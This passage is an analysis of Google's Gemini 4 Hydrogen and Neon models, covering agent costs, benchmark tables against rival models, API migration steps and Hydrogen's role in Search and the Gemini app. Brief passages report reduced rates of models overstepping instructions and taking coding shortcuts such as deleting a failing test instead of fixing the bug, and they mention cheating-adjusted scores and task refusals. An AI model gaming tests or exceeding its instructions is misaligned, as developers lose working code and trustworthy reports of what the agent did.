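Hydrogen is a large improvement on Gemini 3.8 Flash and looks competitive with other companies' models in its class. But the evidence on coding is mixed. Google's comparison with rivals includes only two coding benchmarks, and Hydrogen leads on one. Its low price also saves less money if it uses many more tokens than a rival.

Google launched Hydrogen on 12 November for "cost-efficient agentic coding and debugging", according to its *Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026). The company still recommends Carbon or Argon for design decisions and for bugs whose cause is unclear. It recommends Hydrogen for writing code, running tests and checking changes, according to *Google、新 AI モデル「Gemini 4 Hydrogen」を発表。日常のコーディングやエージェント作業向けに速度と効率を重視* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site HelenTech. The Flash models used to do this work, and Google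 Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* calls them the "primary agentic workhorse" of the Gemini 3 family.

### Why speed and price matter so much for an agent

Suppose a calendar app shows some meetings an hour late after the clocks change. A coding agent might fix it like this:

1. It searches the code for anything that handles time and reads the likely files.
2. It finds that the app stores each meeting's distance from universal time instead of its time zone, and plans a fix.
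3. It edits two files.
4. It runs the tests, and three fail because they expect the old format.
5. It reads the errors, repairs the code that still uses the old format, and runs the tests again until they pass.

The model has to stop whenever it needs a result from a tool, so a job like this could easily take 20 model calls. The developer would wait five minutes if each call took 15 seconds, but two minutes if each took six. In a chat, the faster model would save nine seconds per reply.

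Costs grow faster than the number of calls because the harness usually resends the whole history with each call. If the first call contains 10,000 tokens and the history grows by 2,000 tokens per call, 20 calls send 580,000 tokens. At Hydrogen's $1.50 per million input tokens, that costs 87 cents before any discount for repeated text, compared with 1.5 cents for the first call.

A fast, cheap model can be a bad choice if it makes many mistakes, because each mistake leads to more calls. Google reports progress on both speed and reliability. *谷歌发布 Gemini 4 Hydrogen 模型* (杨, 2026) reports that at its default thinking level, Hydrogen finishes tasks 2.5 times as fast as 3.8 Flash, and that its Terminal-Bench 4.1 score is 57%, up from 18.2%. HelenTech adds that Hydrogen makes less than a fifth as many unsupported claims, leaves unrelated files alone, and adapts when a tool call fails or a search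 finds nothing.

According to 杨, Google also told developers that Hydrogen oversteps its instructions up to 81% less often and that misbehavior such as taking shortcuts in coding and tool use is down 12-fold. One such shortcut would be deleting a failing test instead of fixing the bug. The 12-fold reduction is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because a fall from 12% of tasks to 1% would matter much more than a fall from 1.2% to 0.1%.

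### How Hydrogen compares with its rivals

Google DeepMind compares Hydrogen with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra on ten benchmarks. The highest score in each row is in bold.

| Field | Benchmark | Hydrogen | Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | SWE-sweep | **13.5%** | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 57.0% | **63.9%** | — |
| Knowledge work | Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | **71.6%** | 60.4% | 69.8% |
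| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | **76.1%** | 71.8% | 60.2% |
| Knowledge work | Vending-Bench 2 | **$14,549** | $11,165 | $9,107 |
| Computer use | OSWorld-2.1 | 77.6% | **83.9%** | 74.2% |
| Images | MKA | **53.4%** | 52.0% | 43.8% |
| Images | Chartography | **66.6%** | 61.6% | 63.2% |
| Reasoning | HLE-Diamond | **58.8%** | 53.3% | 47.3% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 51.4% | **59.9%** | 58.3% |

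Hydrogen leads on seven of the ten benchmarks, but on only one of the two for coding. That one is SWE-sweep, which, according to HelenTech, tests whether a model can find and fix bugs without breaking the rest of the code. Hydrogen scores more than twice as high as Terra and more than four times as high as Sonnet. It still fails about 86% of the tasks, so the benchmark is more useful for judging how it handles very hard bugs than the everyday ones Google recommends it for.

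On Terminal-Bench, Sonnet is about seven points ahead. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the previous version of this benchmark had 66 tasks, covering system administration, data processing, model training and security as well as software engineering. If version 4.1 is about the same size, Sonnet leads by four or five tasks, while Hydrogen beats 3.8 Flash by about 26, which is far too many to be due to chance.

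The 70 tasks in the science version of Terminal-Bench come from real research, and an agent passes a task only if its work passes every test. Hydrogen scores lower than both rivals, by about seven and eight points. A laboratory that wants an agent to write analysis code should probably try Sonnet or Terra as well.

Hydrogen's 76.1% on AutomationBench-AA isn't comparable to Carbon's 53.9% on AutomationBench. AutomationBench-AA is Artificial Analysis's own version of the benchmark, run on 657 private tasks. A model gets nothing for a task if it breaks one of the task's guardrails, and otherwise gets credit for the share of the goals it completes. Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 42.5% on the version Google used for Carbon, while Sonnet, a smaller model than Opus, scored 71.8% on Artificial Analysis's version.

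HLE-Diamond is a refined 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Half the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, and 272 of them include an image. When Artificial Analysis runs the test, the model answers without tools, and a second model checks the answer against the official one. Hydrogen's 5.5-point lead over Sonnet is a good result for a cheap model, but answering exam questions has little in common with repairing software.

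### Why does Hydrogen beat Carbon on SWE-sweep?

Google's tables for Hydrogen and Carbon include the same versions of six benchmarks, and Carbon scores higher on five of them. Hydrogen scored higher on SWE-sweep, with 13.5% to Carbon's 9.6%, which is surprising because Google markets Carbon as the better model for hard software engineering.

A different harness could explain it, since Neon scored about three times as high in Google's harness as in the shared Mini-SWE one. Google DeepMind doesn't name the harness for Hydrogen or Carbon, but Carbon's score probably came from Mini-SWE, and Hydrogen's may have too. Sonnet's 3.1% in the Hydrogen table is close to the 3.6% that Opus 5.5 scored in Mini-SWE, and well below the 10.1% that Opus scored in Anthropic's harness. This is weak evidence, since Sonnet might score 3.1% in either harness.

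If the harness was the same, the thinking level may have differed, because Carbon has no xhigh level. Hydrogen's score is also very close to Neon's 12.8% in Mini-SWE, as one might expect if Google ran both at xhigh, but Google's tables don't give the levels. Google may also have trained the two newer models more heavily on this kind of bug, which would produce the same pattern.

The difference could be due to chance, since it would be only eight tasks on a benchmark of 200. This score is therefore not a good reason for a developer with a difficult bug to choose Hydrogen over Carbon.

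Hydrogen's results against Argon are more useful to buyers. Hydrogen scored higher on Agents' Last Exam, OSWorld and Vending-Bench, slightly lower on Terminal-Bench-Science, and five points lower on Chartography. On these tests, a model in Google's everyday tier roughly matched Argon, which Google had launched a month earlier as its most capable model.

### What outsiders have found

LeMagIT's *IA : Gemini 4 Hydrogen pèche (lui aussi) par gourmandise* (2026), a French trade press article, describes Hydrogen as a good replacement for 3.8 Flash and close to Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Its main criticism is that Hydrogen uses too many tokens, which it attributes to the model's long reasoning. The reasoning has become easier to read, which should help developers understand why an agent made a particular change.

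Hydrogen also did well on some outside leaderboards that Google cited at launch. It ranked fifth on Agent Arena, HelenTech reports, while Argon was 11th by late November. It came first on a tax work test from the evaluation company Vals AI and tied for first on a legal research test. Only the Agent Arena result has much bearing on coding, though that ranking covers agent work in general.

Google has also published six developers' projects in *See what 6 builders are making with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (McHugh-Johnson, 2026), including an interactive moth, a koi pond made of 3D blocks and a rainy science-fiction sky. They show that Hydrogen can produce attractive graphics. But Google picked them, and building a small demo from scratch is quite different from changing a few lines in a large program that other people depend on.

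There is little public evidence from outside Google on that second kind of work. A company could run its own test cheaply by giving Hydrogen and the model it already uses the same 20 or 30 old bugs, then comparing how many each fixes, how long each takes and the total cost.

### Thinking levels and the token bill

Hydrogen's default thinking level is high. Google Cloud recommends low for large numbers of simple requests, medium for moderately complex tasks, and high for problems that take several steps or repeated tool use. The new xhigh level allows the most reasoning, and Google intends it for the hardest mathematics, science, formal verification (proving that code meets its specification) and long software projects.

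The extra reasoning raises Hydrogen's score on the Intelligence Index modestly, from 51 to 54, but a developer would pay for the extra tokens at every step the agent takes. For the calendar bug, a developer might start with medium or high and try xhigh only if the agent got stuck.

Aleinikov (2026), in *Gemini 4 Hydrogen vs Claude Opus 5.5*, compares Hydrogen's score of 54 with 58 for Opus. Opus costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Hydrogen's prices are 37.5% of those, so it could use about 2.7 times as many tokens as Opus, in the same mix of input and output, before it cost more. LeMagIT describes Hydrogen as wordy, so it would be wise to measure its token use before switching.

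### Using Hydrogen with Carbon

Alongside Hydrogen, Google added a feature called Orchestrator to Antigravity, which switches between models within a session so that developers can use more than one on the same job. For the calendar bug, Carbon could work out why the times are wrong and plan the repair, and Hydrogen could then edit the files and run the tests.

In Google's tests on Terminal-Bench 4.0, this arrangement came close to Carbon's success rate while finishing 19% faster and using 24% less quota, according to 杨. At that rate, a subscriber could finish about a third more tasks before reaching the limit.

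Orchestrator could give Hydrogen a step that needs Carbon. Gizchina's *Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen Launches with Faster AI and Smarter Search* (2026) says the real test of the feature is whether the hand-off is smooth in daily use. Smith (2026), in *Google’s Gemini 4 Hydrogen Turns Model Choice Into a Routing Decision*, argues that controlling these routing decisions is becoming more important for software teams. If an automatic router chooses the model, a team may find it harder to predict its costs or trace a bad edit to its source.

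### Trying it free and moving from 3.8 Flash

Hydrogen was the only Gemini 4 model with a free API tier as of 16 November, according to Digital Matters' *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Is Generally Available* (2026), so developers can test their own prompts before paying. Using Hydrogen in Antigravity requires an AI Pro or Ultra subscription. Hydrogen is also the default model for the Antigravity agent in Gemini Managed Agents, Google's service for running agents on developers' behalf.

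Moving a program from 3.8 Flash takes more than a new model name. Google Cloud lists these changes:

| Part of the program | Change for Hydrogen |
|---|---|
| Model name | Replace `gemini-3.8-flash` with `gemini-4-hydrogen` |
| Google's programming library | Install at least version 2.34.0 for Python or 2.32.0 for JavaScript |
| Reasoning | Replace `thinking_budget` or the "minimal" level with low, medium, high or xhigh |
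| Repeated text | Remove explicit caching, and put fixed text of 4,096 tokens or more at the start of the prompt |
| Thought signatures | Keep them from all earlier turns and send them back |
| Sampling | Remove `temperature`, `top_p`, `top_k` and the frequency and presence penalties |
| Replies | Stop asking for several alternatives at once or writing the start of the model's reply |
| Long output | Set `max_output_tokens` above 65,536 so that the library continues automatically |

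Developers switching to Hydrogen need to update their reasoning settings first, because its API rejects requests that contain the old ones. Hydrogen also has no "minimal" setting, which could make it a poor fit for very simple jobs such as sorting messages, where any reasoning adds cost and delay.

The caching change matters most for agents because they send the same instructions and files on every call, and caching lets Google reuse its processing of text it has already received. If a program puts something that changes, such as the current time, at the top of the prompt, the text no longer matches and Google can't reuse the earlier processing.

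Thought signatures are encoded records of the model's earlier reasoning. A program returns them so the model can resume its plan after each tool call. Sampling settings control how much the wording varies between runs, and some developers reduced this variation to get repeatable results. For Gemini 3 models, Google Cloud suggests writing explicit rules into the standing instructions instead, which controls the output less directly.

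Google Cloud also warns that token counts may rise after an upgrade because its newer systems count parts of a request that the old ones missed. Some of the increase may therefore not come from Hydrogen's reasoning. Developers have time to check, since Google Cloud plans to keep 3.8 Flash until at least 2 September 2027, and the older model remains cheaper until 31 December 2026.

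## What changed in Google Search and the free Gemini app?

On 12 November, Google opened Hydrogen to developers, made it the default model in AI Mode and offered it in the free Gemini app. Many people now get answers from Hydrogen without having chosen it or knowing its name.

### Which model answers where

Stein (2026) reports in *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* that the upgrade to Search is worldwide. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* that it covers all AI Mode users, whether or not they subscribe.

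Hydrogen replaced the Flash models, but perhaps not the same one for everybody. In August, Google gave 3.7 Flash in AI Mode only to AI Pro and Ultra subscribers, according to Southern (2026), in *Google Brings Gemini 3.7 Flash To AI Mode In Search*. It brought 3.8 Flash to AI Mode in September. Google's before-and-after picture for the Hydrogen launch, reproduced by Лазовский in *Google выпустила Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, shows results from 3.5 Flash, a model from May. Some free users may therefore have gone straight from 3.5 Flash to Hydrogen, which would be a bigger jump than from 3.8 Flash.

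AI Overviews, a separate feature, are the short summaries that Google places above the ordinary results for some searches. Google made Gemini 3 their default model in January 2026, according to its article *Just ask anything*. Southern reports that Google now uses Hydrogen for the hardest AI Overview questions, which implies that another model still answers the rest. That would make sense, because someone looking up a post office's opening hours gains little from extra reasoning.

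Since January, people have been able to ask a follow-up question from an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode. They might read a summary generated by one model and then get answers about it from Hydrogen.

### How query fan-out works

Both features have to find information on the web before they can summarize it. For questions with several parts, Google uses a method called query fan-out, which splits the question into smaller searches, runs them at the same time and merges the results.

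Suppose someone asks: "Can two of us spend the weekend of 12 March in Lisbon for €600, not counting flights, and where can we eat? My wife has celiac disease." Few web pages cover all of that, so a single search would probably miss something. With fan-out, the process might go like this (the searches and prices are invented):

1. The model works out the requirements: two people, two nights, €600 in total, and food without gluten, a protein in wheat that makes people with celiac disease ill. It could go wrong immediately by taking €600 as the budget for each person.
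2. It writes several searches, such as "Lisbon double room 12 to 14 March", "Lisbon restaurants safe for celiacs", "Lisbon restaurants open Sunday" and "Lisbon transit pass price". If it doesn't write one about tourist tax, the budget will probably leave the tax out.
3. Google runs the searches together and collects pages for each. Some of the pages may be wrong or old. A hotel page might show the price for January, and a list of restaurants might include one that has closed.
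4. The model merges what it found. It adds €340 for the hotel, €180 for food and €60 for transport and museums, and concludes that the trip costs €580. If the hotel really charges €200 a night in March instead of €170, the trip costs €640 and is over budget.
5. It writes the answer and adds links. A link can lead to a real page that doesn't support the sentence beside it. For example, a restaurant's home page might advertise "gluten-free options" without saying whether the kitchen keeps them away from flour.

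An early mistake carries through to the finished answer, which looks as tidy as a correct one. A traveler would be wise to open the links about the hotel's price and the restaurant's kitchen, since mistakes there would hurt most.

A better model should help with most of these steps. It can read the question more carefully, run searches that a weaker model would miss, and notice when two pages contradict each other. But it can't do much about step 3 if every page it receives has the same outdated price. Google's booking feature might help there, because it checks prices and availability and links to a page where the user can finish booking, though it wouldn't settle the question about the kitchen.

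### What Google says has improved

*Google Search Gets Major Upgrade With Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes two Google executives on the launch. Nick Fox called it a "massive upgrade", and Robby Stein, who runs product development for Search, called it "the biggest model upgrade to Search yet".

Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026) reports Google's claim that Search now copes better with multi-part questions, very specific requests and typos that are hard to decipher. Google also says that Hydrogen follows instructions more closely and uses tools better, so Search addresses each part of a question. These improvements apply in all the AI Mode languages that Google's models support.

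*Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers* (Sood, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a light laptop with a long battery life that can also edit video. That person could ask for all three in one question instead of searching for each. The answer might be a table comparing several laptops, since Google also promises more images, comparison tables and custom tools. A custom tool is a small interactive program that Search builds for one question. For the Lisbon trip, it could be a calculator that updates the total when the traveler changes the number of nights.

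Google made much the same promises for the previous generation. When it put Gemini 3 Pro into AI Mode in November 2025, Google said query fan-out was "getting a major upgrade" and would run even more searches. It also advertised visual layouts and interactive tools made for each user. Hydrogen may well do all of this better, but the announcements describe the improvement almost entirely in words, so its size is unclear.

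Neither Newsroom America nor Sood reports an accuracy rate for Search with Hydrogen or an error rate for its links. Google's closest figure, the fivefold drop in unsupported claims since 3.8 Flash, describes the model rather than the answers people see in Search. The error rate in Search could be different because the model works from pages it has just retrieved, or because Google may give it less time to reason than it had in the tests.

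### How accurate are the answers?

A small outside test shows that Hydrogen depends heavily on the pages it receives. For *Google's AI Mode model knows little on its own*, dated 18 November, the search marketing company DEJAN asked Hydrogen about DEJAN. Without search results, the model guessed what the company did from its web address and named none of its products. With search results or the company's home page, it described the company correctly.

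This test covered one little-known company, so it doesn't give an accuracy rate. Hydrogen could presumably answer far more questions about Lisbon without searching. DEJAN also sells help with appearing in search results, which is worth more if AI answers depend on those results. Still, the finding fits how fan-out works. At least for obscure subjects, answer quality depends heavily on step 3, and a model that faithfully reproduces its sources will repeat their mistakes.

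Larger studies of AI answers need a different kind of care, because each one describes only the model that Google was using at the time. Google has changed models often:

| Date | Change in Search | Who got it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in AI Mode | US Pro and Ultra subscribers who selected "Thinking" |
| January 2026 | Gemini 3 as the default for AI Overviews | Everyone |
| August 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash in AI Mode | Pro and Ultra subscribers |
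| 13 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon in AI Mode | Pro and Ultra subscribers |
| 10 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon in AI Mode | Ultra subscribers |
| 12 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen as the default in AI Mode, and for the hardest AI Overview questions | Everyone |
| By 16 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon in AI Mode | Pro subscribers as well |

A study from before 12 November therefore can't give Hydrogen's error rate in Search. It can still help identify the kinds of mistake to look for, such as links that don't support the text, because Hydrogen works from retrieved pages in the same general way. Even today, a study of AI Overviews wouldn't describe AI Mode well, because Hydrogen writes only some of the Overviews.

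The model in use has also become harder to identify. *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google has removed the model's name from the top of the AI Mode screen. Rajan Patel of Google confirmed the removal, along with Carbon's arrival for Pro subscribers. Most users probably won't miss the label, but a researcher who saves a screenshot of a wrong answer now also needs to note the date, the subscription and any model selected from the menu.

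Personalization also complicates testing, because two people who ask the same question may get different answers. Google offers Personal Intelligence, an optional feature that tailors answers to the user, in nearly 200 countries without a subscription. A tester would want to switch it off. Google also plans to let people connect their Google Calendar, which could help the Lisbon traveler plan around existing appointments.

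### What it means for websites

Sood expects that people will no longer have to keep "jumping between websites" to find what they need. This is convenient for users but worries publishers. A travel site that pays someone to visit Lisbon's gluten-free restaurants earns money when readers see its ads or subscribe. If AI Mode lists the three best restaurants, many readers will have no reason to visit the site, even though the answer relies on the site's work.

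Stein says Hydrogen's reasoning connects users to "a broader range of helpful links than before", including sites they might not otherwise have found. Four weeks earlier, Google had announced clearer links and more context about sources in AI Mode and AI Overviews (Budaraju, 2026, *More ways to connect with the web from Search*).

Both sides could be right. An answer that links to eight sites instead of four gives more publishers a chance of being visited, but if half as many readers click, total visits still fall. A broader range of links might then help a small specialist site while hurting a large one that used to appear at the top of the results. To settle the matter, Google would need to publish how many people click through from AI answers and how many clicked when the same searches produced only ordinary results.

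Google also says that search queries reached an all-time high last quarter. That doesn't refute the publishers' objection either. If searches rose by 10% and the share that led to a website visit fell by 20%, websites would still get 12% fewer visits.

Two days after the launch, Southern (2026) reported in *Core Update, ChatGPT Business Hub & AI Mode's New Model* that some site owners were planning for less search traffic. These owners expect a decline, but they may be wrong about its size or cause.

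The cause of any loss of visitors in November will be especially hard to establish, because Google started a core update, a broad revision of how it ranks websites, two days before it switched AI Mode to Hydrogen. A site that lost visitors that week might have dropped in the rankings, lost clicks to AI answers, or both.

Site owners can partly separate the effects of AI answers from those of the core update with Search Console, Google's free reporting tool for websites. Suppose a page appeared in search results 10,000 times a week and ranked third both before and after the change, but its weekly visits fell from 800 to 600. A lower ranking wouldn't explain that loss, so AI answers would be a plausible cause. If the page had dropped from third place to ninth, the core update would be the more likely cause. Interest in topics such as Christmas gifts and tax returns also varies by season, so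 owners should compare the figures with the same weeks of the previous year.

### What free users get in the Gemini app

The Gemini app is Google's chatbot, which people use for writing, planning and looking things up. Rakt (2026), in *Gemini vient de lancer une importante mise à jour gratuite*, reports that Hydrogen is free in the app, whereas only subscribers got Argon in October. Since Hydrogen roughly matches Argon, free users now have about what subscribers got a month earlier, if the app uses a thinking level similar to the one tested.

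Лазовский reports that Hydrogen follows instructions in the app more closely and keeps better track of long conversations. It is supposed to stick to a requested style and format when it writes emails, edits text or prepares documents. For example, if a tenant asks for a polite letter of no more than 150 words to a landlord, then three rounds of changes, a model that loses track of the conversation may return 250 words by the third.

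Hydrogen can also use Gmail, Google Drive, Airtable and Dropbox for tasks with several steps. The tenant could ask it to find the lease in Drive and the landlord's last message in Gmail before writing the letter. The letter is easier to check than an answer from the web, because the tenant can compare its dates and rent with those two documents.

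## How close does Google say Gemini 4 Neon comes to Carbon?

Google says Neon finishes tasks about three times as fast as Carbon for less money and beats it at some kinds of work. Google still calls Carbon its most capable model overall, according to AlternativeTo's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon, claiming 3x faster task completion* (2026). Google's published scores for the two models are very close, with Neon slightly ahead on most of the benchmarks they share.

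### Access and settings

Google made Neon available to paying customers on the day it announced the model. Developers can use it through the paid Gemini API, and companies can use it through Gemini for Business. AI Pro and Ultra subscribers can select it in the Gemini app and in Antigravity. When Google released Carbon eight days earlier, only Ultra subscribers got it in the app.

The Free Press Journal reports that Google suggests app users try Neon for jobs such as analyzing billing statements and cross-checking receipts. Google says companies can use Neon to combine spreadsheets, PDFs, charts, audio and video in its million-token context window and turn them into a finished document.

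Neon's default thinking level is high, one step below xhigh. Carbon has no xhigh level, so some comparisons use Neon at xhigh and Carbon at high. On the Intelligence Index, for example, Neon scored 61 at xhigh, while Carbon ran at high. AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026) reports that Neon's scores on two coding benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and FrontierCode 2.0, were measured at high. Google's table doesn't give the level for each row.

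In *Gemini 4 Neon is a great model*, the developer Copes (2026) recommends staying on high because the extra thinking at xhigh is rarely worth it. Neon even scored lower at xhigh on GDP.pdf, a test of visual reasoning, where Artificial Analysis measured 33.4% at high and 28.0% at xhigh.

### Is Neon really three times as fast?

Neither AlternativeTo nor the Free Press Journal gives a thinking level for this claim, but Artificial Analysis's measurements can be used to estimate the levels at which it could hold.

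Neon writes about 110 tokens per second and Carbon about 57, so Neon would finish 1.9 times as fast if both wrote the same number of tokens. At xhigh, Neon writes about 15% more tokens than Carbon, which reduces its speed advantage to about 1.7 times. That agrees with the times Artificial Analysis recorded, 21 minutes per task for Neon and 36 for Carbon.

To be three times as fast as Carbon, Neon would have to write about a third fewer tokens. This is plausible at the high level, where Artificial Analysis found that Neon costs less than half as much per task as Carbon does at its standard price. Neon's tokens are only 25% cheaper, so it must also use at least a third fewer of them, which would make it about 2.9 times as fast. Google estimates a smaller cost saving at that level, 32%, which by the same arithmetic gives a speedup of only about 2.1 times. Both speed estimates are rough, because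 they ignore time spent waiting for tools and assume that Neon writes equally fast at both levels.

The speed claim and the score of 61 therefore probably come from different settings. If a job takes Carbon an hour, Neon might take 20 to 30 minutes at the high setting, where its Index score matches Carbon's. At xhigh, Neon scores one point higher than Carbon but would take about 35 minutes.

### Neon and Carbon on the same benchmarks

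Google DeepMind publishes separate tables for Neon and Carbon. Apart from the Intelligence Index, nine benchmarks appear in both under the same name and version. Both tables also include Claude Opus 5.5, whose scores help show whether the tests were run the same way.

| Benchmark | Neon | Carbon | Opus 5.5 in Neon's table | Opus 5.5 in Carbon's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index v2.2 | **70.9%** | 70.4% | 70.1% | 70.2% |
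| SWE-sweep (probably Mini-SWE for both) | **12.8%** | 9.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 75.8% | **77.4%** | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| AutomationBench | **56.3%** | 53.9% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Chartography | **73.5%** | 72.5% | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| GraphWalks | 95.2% | **96.2%** | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| RiemannBench | **84.0%** | 72.0% | 80.0% | 69.6% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | **70.5%** | 64.8% | 63.3% | 59.0% |
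| SEC-bench Pro | **90.5%** | 88.2% | — | — |

Neon scores higher than Carbon on seven of the nine benchmarks, usually by three points or less. Its two largest leads, on RiemannBench and Terminal-Bench-Science, are probably misleading. The same Opus model also scores much higher on both in Neon's table than in Carbon's, so something about the tests must have changed. Carbon beat Opus by 2.4 points on RiemannBench and 5.8 on Terminal-Bench-Science, while Neon beats it by 4 and 7.2. Measured this way, Neon's lead over Carbon is less than two points on each.

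Google reports a Terminal-Bench score of 65.2% for both Carbon and Neon, but Carbon's score is on version 4.0 and Neon's is on version 4.1. Opus scored about six points higher on 4.1 than on 4.0, so Carbon might well do better than Neon on the newer version. AiSeek reports that Neon refused 1.98% of the tasks on version 4.0. If refusals count as failures, they could lower its score on that version by up to two points.

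Google's table for Neon leaves out FrontierSWE 2 and Vending-Bench 2, the tests in Carbon's table closest to long-horizon work. Google had included Vending-Bench in Hydrogen's table six days earlier. Google recommends Carbon for long projects, so these scores would have been the most useful for choosing between the two. Neon looks about as capable as Carbon on shorter work, but its ability on multi-day projects is unknown.

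### Neon against Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol

Google compares Neon with one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Bold marks the highest score in each row.

| Field | Benchmark | Neon | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Intelligence Index v5.0.1 | **61** | 59 | 57 |
| General | Vals Index v2.2 | **70.9%** | 70.1% | 66.1% |
| Coding | CursorBench 4.1 | **65.4%** | 58.1% | — |
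| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 65.2% | **65.8%** | 61.5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 46.2% | **47.3%** | 43.8% |
| Coding | SWE-sweep, each developer's harness | **39.0%** | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| Coding | SWE-sweep, Mini-SWE harness | **12.8%** | 3.6% | 11.6% |
| Knowledge work | Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | **75.8%** | 71.6% | 73.0% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench | **56.3%** | 42.5% | 41.3% |
| Reasoning | HLE-Diamond | **71.3%** | 67.9% | 64.0% |
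| Mathematics | RiemannBench | **84.0%** | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | **70.5%** | 63.3% | 68.0% |
| Images and files | MKA | **56.5%** | 53.0% | 52.7% |
| Images and files | Chartography | 73.5% | 66.3% | **75.1%** |
| Video | LVBench | **89.0%** | 83.7% | 87.6% |
| Long context | GraphWalks | **95.2%** | 66.8% | 80.1% |
| Security | CWE-Bench v2 | **70.7%** | 67.1% | 66.0% |
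| Security | SEC-bench Pro | **90.5%** | — | 88.3% |
| Security | WebExploitBench v1.2 | **51.3%** | 37.1% | — |

Neon leads on 16 of the 19 rows, although three of those rows have a score for only one rival. It is 15 points ahead of Sol on GraphWalks and almost 14 ahead of Opus on AutomationBench, but less than a point ahead of Opus on the Vals Index. The RiemannBench scores are all multiples of four points, which is consistent with one attempt per model at 25 problems. If so, Neon solved one more problem than each rival. MKA, which tests work with complicated visual files, is Google's own benchmark.

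Deccan Chronicle's *Google Introduces New Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* (2026) correctly reported that Neon beats Opus and Sol in most of the listed tests, but Google chose the rivals. It left out Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which Artificial Analysis ranks above Neon. Carbon's table included the Fable and Astra models of its time. Leaving them out is reasonable for a mid-priced model, since buyers will mostly compare it with others at a similar price. It is less reasonable given the "frontier-level intelligence" that Kavukcuoglu advertises, because the table doesn't show how far Neon is from the frontier.

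#### Where Neon trails

Two of Neon's three losses are to Opus, and both are small. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, Neon is 0.6 points behind, which is less than one task if this version has about as many tasks as the last. The score is adjusted so that an agent shouldn't gain by cheating.

On FrontierCode 2.0, Neon is 1.1 points behind Carbon. The coding company Cognition runs this benchmark and grades a change by whether the project's maintainers would accept it. Suppose an agent fixes a date error by copying the same 40 lines into three files. The program works and passes its tests, but a maintainer would probably reject the change because anyone who later corrected those lines would have to find all three copies. This score matters more than most of the others to a team that reviews every change an agent makes.

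The third loss is to Sol, on Chartography. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page describes Chartography as a test of reading specialized professional charts, such as the curves doctors use to show how many patients survive over time. The earlier GPT-6 Sol scored only 53.6%, so OpenAI has improved quickly on this test.

#### Two other coding benchmarks

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, originally built CursorBench from requests its own engineers had made to coding agents. Real requests are often short and vague, so an agent has to work out what the engineer wants as well as how to do it. Neon scored 65.4% and Opus 58.1%.

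AutoBaxBench, which isn't in Google's table, tests whether a model writes secure code. The model writes the server side of a web application. Ordinary tests then check that the application works, and simulated attacks check that it is safe. A login page, for example, may pass the ordinary tests but still let in an attacker who types code into the password box. AiSeek reports a score of 76% on the hardest tasks, but that is for the cyber version, which most customers can't use.

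### How the harness changes the SWE-sweep result

Neon's most striking score is its 39.0% on SWE-sweep, almost five times Sol's. It is also the score that depends most on the harness.

Researchers from Meta, Harvard, Stanford and other institutions introduced SWE-sweep in October, according to 杨 (2026), in *全新代码智能体基准 SWE-sweep 发布*. The benchmark contains 100 open-source projects with a total of 4,100 known bugs. The agent gets only the code and has to find the bugs without an error message or any other hint, whereas many coding benchmarks give it a description of the bug to fix.

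For example, a comment might describe a function as sorting invoices by date when the code sorts them by customer. The researchers kept only bugs that an agent could discover this way, from the contents of the project. A fix counts if it passes a hidden test for that bug and all the project's existing tests still pass. If the agent breaks something that used to work, it scores zero for the run.

The average project has 41 known bugs, so Google's percentages translate into these numbers of bugs fixed per project:

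| Harness | Neon | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer's own | 39.0% (16.0 bugs) | 10.1% (4.1 bugs) | 8.3% (3.4 bugs) |
| Mini-SWE for all three | 12.8% (5.2 bugs) | 3.6% (1.5 bugs) | 11.6% (4.8 bugs) |

The first row compares complete products. AiSeek reports that Neon ran in Antigravity, while Opus and Sol ran in harnesses from Anthropic and OpenAI. A good harness could help a lot with a bug hunt. It could divide a large project among several agents, keep a list of suspicious functions, run the tests after every edit, and undo any edit that broke a test.

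The second row comes closer to comparing the models alone, because Mini-SWE gives each model little more than a command line. The model reasons, enters a command, reads the output and repeats. The SWE-bench project uses the same harness to compare language models directly and describes the setup as having "no special scaffold structure".

Neon's lead over Sol falls from 30.7 points to 1.2 because Neon loses 26.2 points when it moves from Antigravity to Mini-SWE, and Sol gains 3.3 when it leaves OpenAI's harness. Most of the original lead therefore came from Antigravity, or from how Google ran it, and not from a difference between the models. Neon keeps more of its lead over Opus, and still fixes more than three times as many bugs as Opus in the shared harness.

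The remaining 1.2 points are about 49 bugs if Google used the full benchmark. Sol could lose that many by breaking a test in ten more projects than Neon did, so the two are roughly level. Hydrogen's larger lead over Carbon, about 160 bugs, is unlikely to be due to chance.

#### What did Antigravity add?

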